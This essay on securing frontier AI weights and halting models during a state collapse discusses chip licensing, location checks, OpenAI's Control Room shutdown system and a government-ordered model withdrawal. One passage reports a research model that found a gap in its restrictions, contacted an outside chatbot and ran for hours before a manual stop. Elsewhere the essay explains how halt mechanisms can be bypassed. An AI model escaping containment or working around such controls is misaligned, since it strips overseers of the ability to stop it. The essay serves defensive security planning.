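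Scher and Thiergart describe chips that could prove their location. Several servers at known places send the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a private key that only it holds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A thief can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner, so a chip in Chechnya can't appear to be in Virginia.

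This fails if the thief extracts the private key, because a cheap computer in Virginia could then sign the answers. Scher and Thiergart discuss sealed enclosures that would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They estimate that one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips, but most of the methods they cover need years of research.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose renewable authorisation, which would disable a chip rather than only locate it. Each chip would hold a digitally signed licence with an expiry date, check the signature and date, and stop working after that date.

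The length of a chip's licence determines how long a thief can use the chip and how long an honest owner can go without contacting the licensing office. If chips renew their licences every day and each licence lasts 30 days, a hospital can keep its servers running through an outage of up to 30 days, but a militia that seizes the servers can also use them for up to 30 days. Cutting the licence to two days would stop the militia sooner, but a failure at the licensing office over a long weekend would switch off every chip in the system.

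| Protection | If the site loses its network | If the authority disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Shut-off command | Machine keeps running | Nobody sends the command |
| Location check | Chip can't answer | Nobody acts on the answer |
| Licence that must be renewed | Chip stops when the licence expires | Every chip stops, including lawful ones |
| Need for the maker's parts | Machine stops eventually | Works only if the maker stops supplying parts |
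| Enclosure that destroys the chip | Still works | Still works |

A second licensing office in another country would keep lawful chips running if the first one disappeared. But each office needs a secret key to sign licences, so a second office would give unpaid guards another key to protect. Anyone who captured it could license stolen chips for as long as they liked.

All of these devices protect the hardware, but they don't stop someone who has already copied the weights from running them elsewhere on ordinary chips, millions of which already exist.

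### The halts that exist now

OpenAI can halt the output of its own models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, using a central system that also tracks research jobs, according to its *Control Room*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for each stage from training to public release.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitor marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system is restored. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for taking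 a model down.

Refusing to run without permission is the right design for a collapse, since a site that loses contact with headquarters would stop running models automatically. But OpenAI built the system to stop models that misbehave, and it depends on OpenAI's own software, which checks for permission. A thief would run the weights on software without that check. Halting a model also leaves its weights on the site's machines.

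Seven weeks before the Chinese report, an automatic shutdown failed at OpenAI. On 20 September, a research model there found a gap in its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The job ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. No weights left the company, but sending a one-terabyte model over a fast line takes about 2.2 hours, less time than the job kept running.

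Governments have shown that they can have a model withdrawn. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) adds that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic obeyed the order, although it thought the flaw was narrow and the order unjustified.

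The order was an "is informed" letter, according to the Harvard Law Review. The government uses these letters to impose an export licence requirement on a company immediately, without the usual public notice. About two weeks later, the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

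The case is an encouraging precedent for a collapse only in its speed. It relied on the department having an official to sign the letter, and on Anthropic having staff at work on a Friday evening and reason to fear the courts if it refused. Any of these could be missing in a collapse. The order also only restricted access to the model. As Rozenshtein points out, the weights of a model that people use over the internet never leave the company's servers, and nothing in the order as Anthropic described it required the company to delete them. An engineer or a soldier inside the data centre could have copied them as easily during the ban as before.

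The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that such a rule could shut out the researchers needed to fix the problem. In a crisis, it could also shut out the people guarding the weights.

### What outside governments could prepare

Foreign help arrives slowly unless someone has planned it. Project Sapphire took months to prepare and four weeks to pack, but an engineer can copy a model in an afternoon. A government that wanted to help would need to know beforehand which sites in the failing state held weights, who could delete them, and whom to call at night. It could also agree with the developer on what would trigger deletion, such as losing contact with a site for 12 hours.

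Gekker and colleagues recommend several projects that would help, though they did not design them for state collapse. The experts they consulted ranked standards for the most demanding security tests second for cost-effectiveness and shared incident response plans third. They also put a sealed, tamper-resistant device for holding weights among the ten most important priorities. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from its advice. That is a reason to check the ranking against other experts, but the incident response plans would be cheap even if they were less useful than the ranking suggests.

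Mistrust could stop the help from arriving. In March 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, wrote to Yeltsin that the Americans meant to inventory all Russian nuclear weapons to bring them under US control. Primakov still thought useful agreements were possible. An AI company would have better grounds for suspicion, because a rescuer could secretly keep a copy of the company's weights.

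A foreign government that helps with a rescue should therefore never hold the key. It could store an encrypted backup, as Luxembourg does for Estonia's registers, while people chosen by the developer held pieces of the key in other countries. It could also send technicians to watch the local staff destroy the disks. Offering visas to the engineers and their families would make them harder to threaten, though the government might be tempted to hire the engineers itself.

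### Tests that would show whether it works

The simplest test is to order a deletion at a working site and then search for what is left. A separate team could first hide 20 harmless marked files where stray copies tend to collect, such as backups, crash records and laptops. If the searchers find 18 of the 20, they are probably finding about 90 percent of such files. If they also find nine previously unknown real copies, there were probably about ten in total, with one still missing. This estimate assumes that the real copies are about as hard to find as the marked files.

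The company should then, as a drill, restore the model from its encrypted backup without contacting half of the key holders. A company that has done this once will be less afraid to delete a threatened copy.

Showing that a shutdown system is reliable takes many drills. A system that fails one time in ten would still pass 30 drills in a row about 4 percent of the time, because 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100 with similar confidence takes about 300 drills without a failure. OpenAI could run that many automatically on small jobs. Some of them should begin with an engineer unplugging the site's network cable or switching off Control Room, because in a war the shutdown may have to work after other systems have failed.

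The hardest test would simulate someone capturing the hardware. The developer could load dummy weights onto the chips in a powered rack, give outside testers the rack, one cooperative technician and three days, and see whether they could extract the weights. For licensed chips, the licensing office could stop responding for a week without warning and count how many lawful machines stopped and how many supposedly stolen ones kept running.
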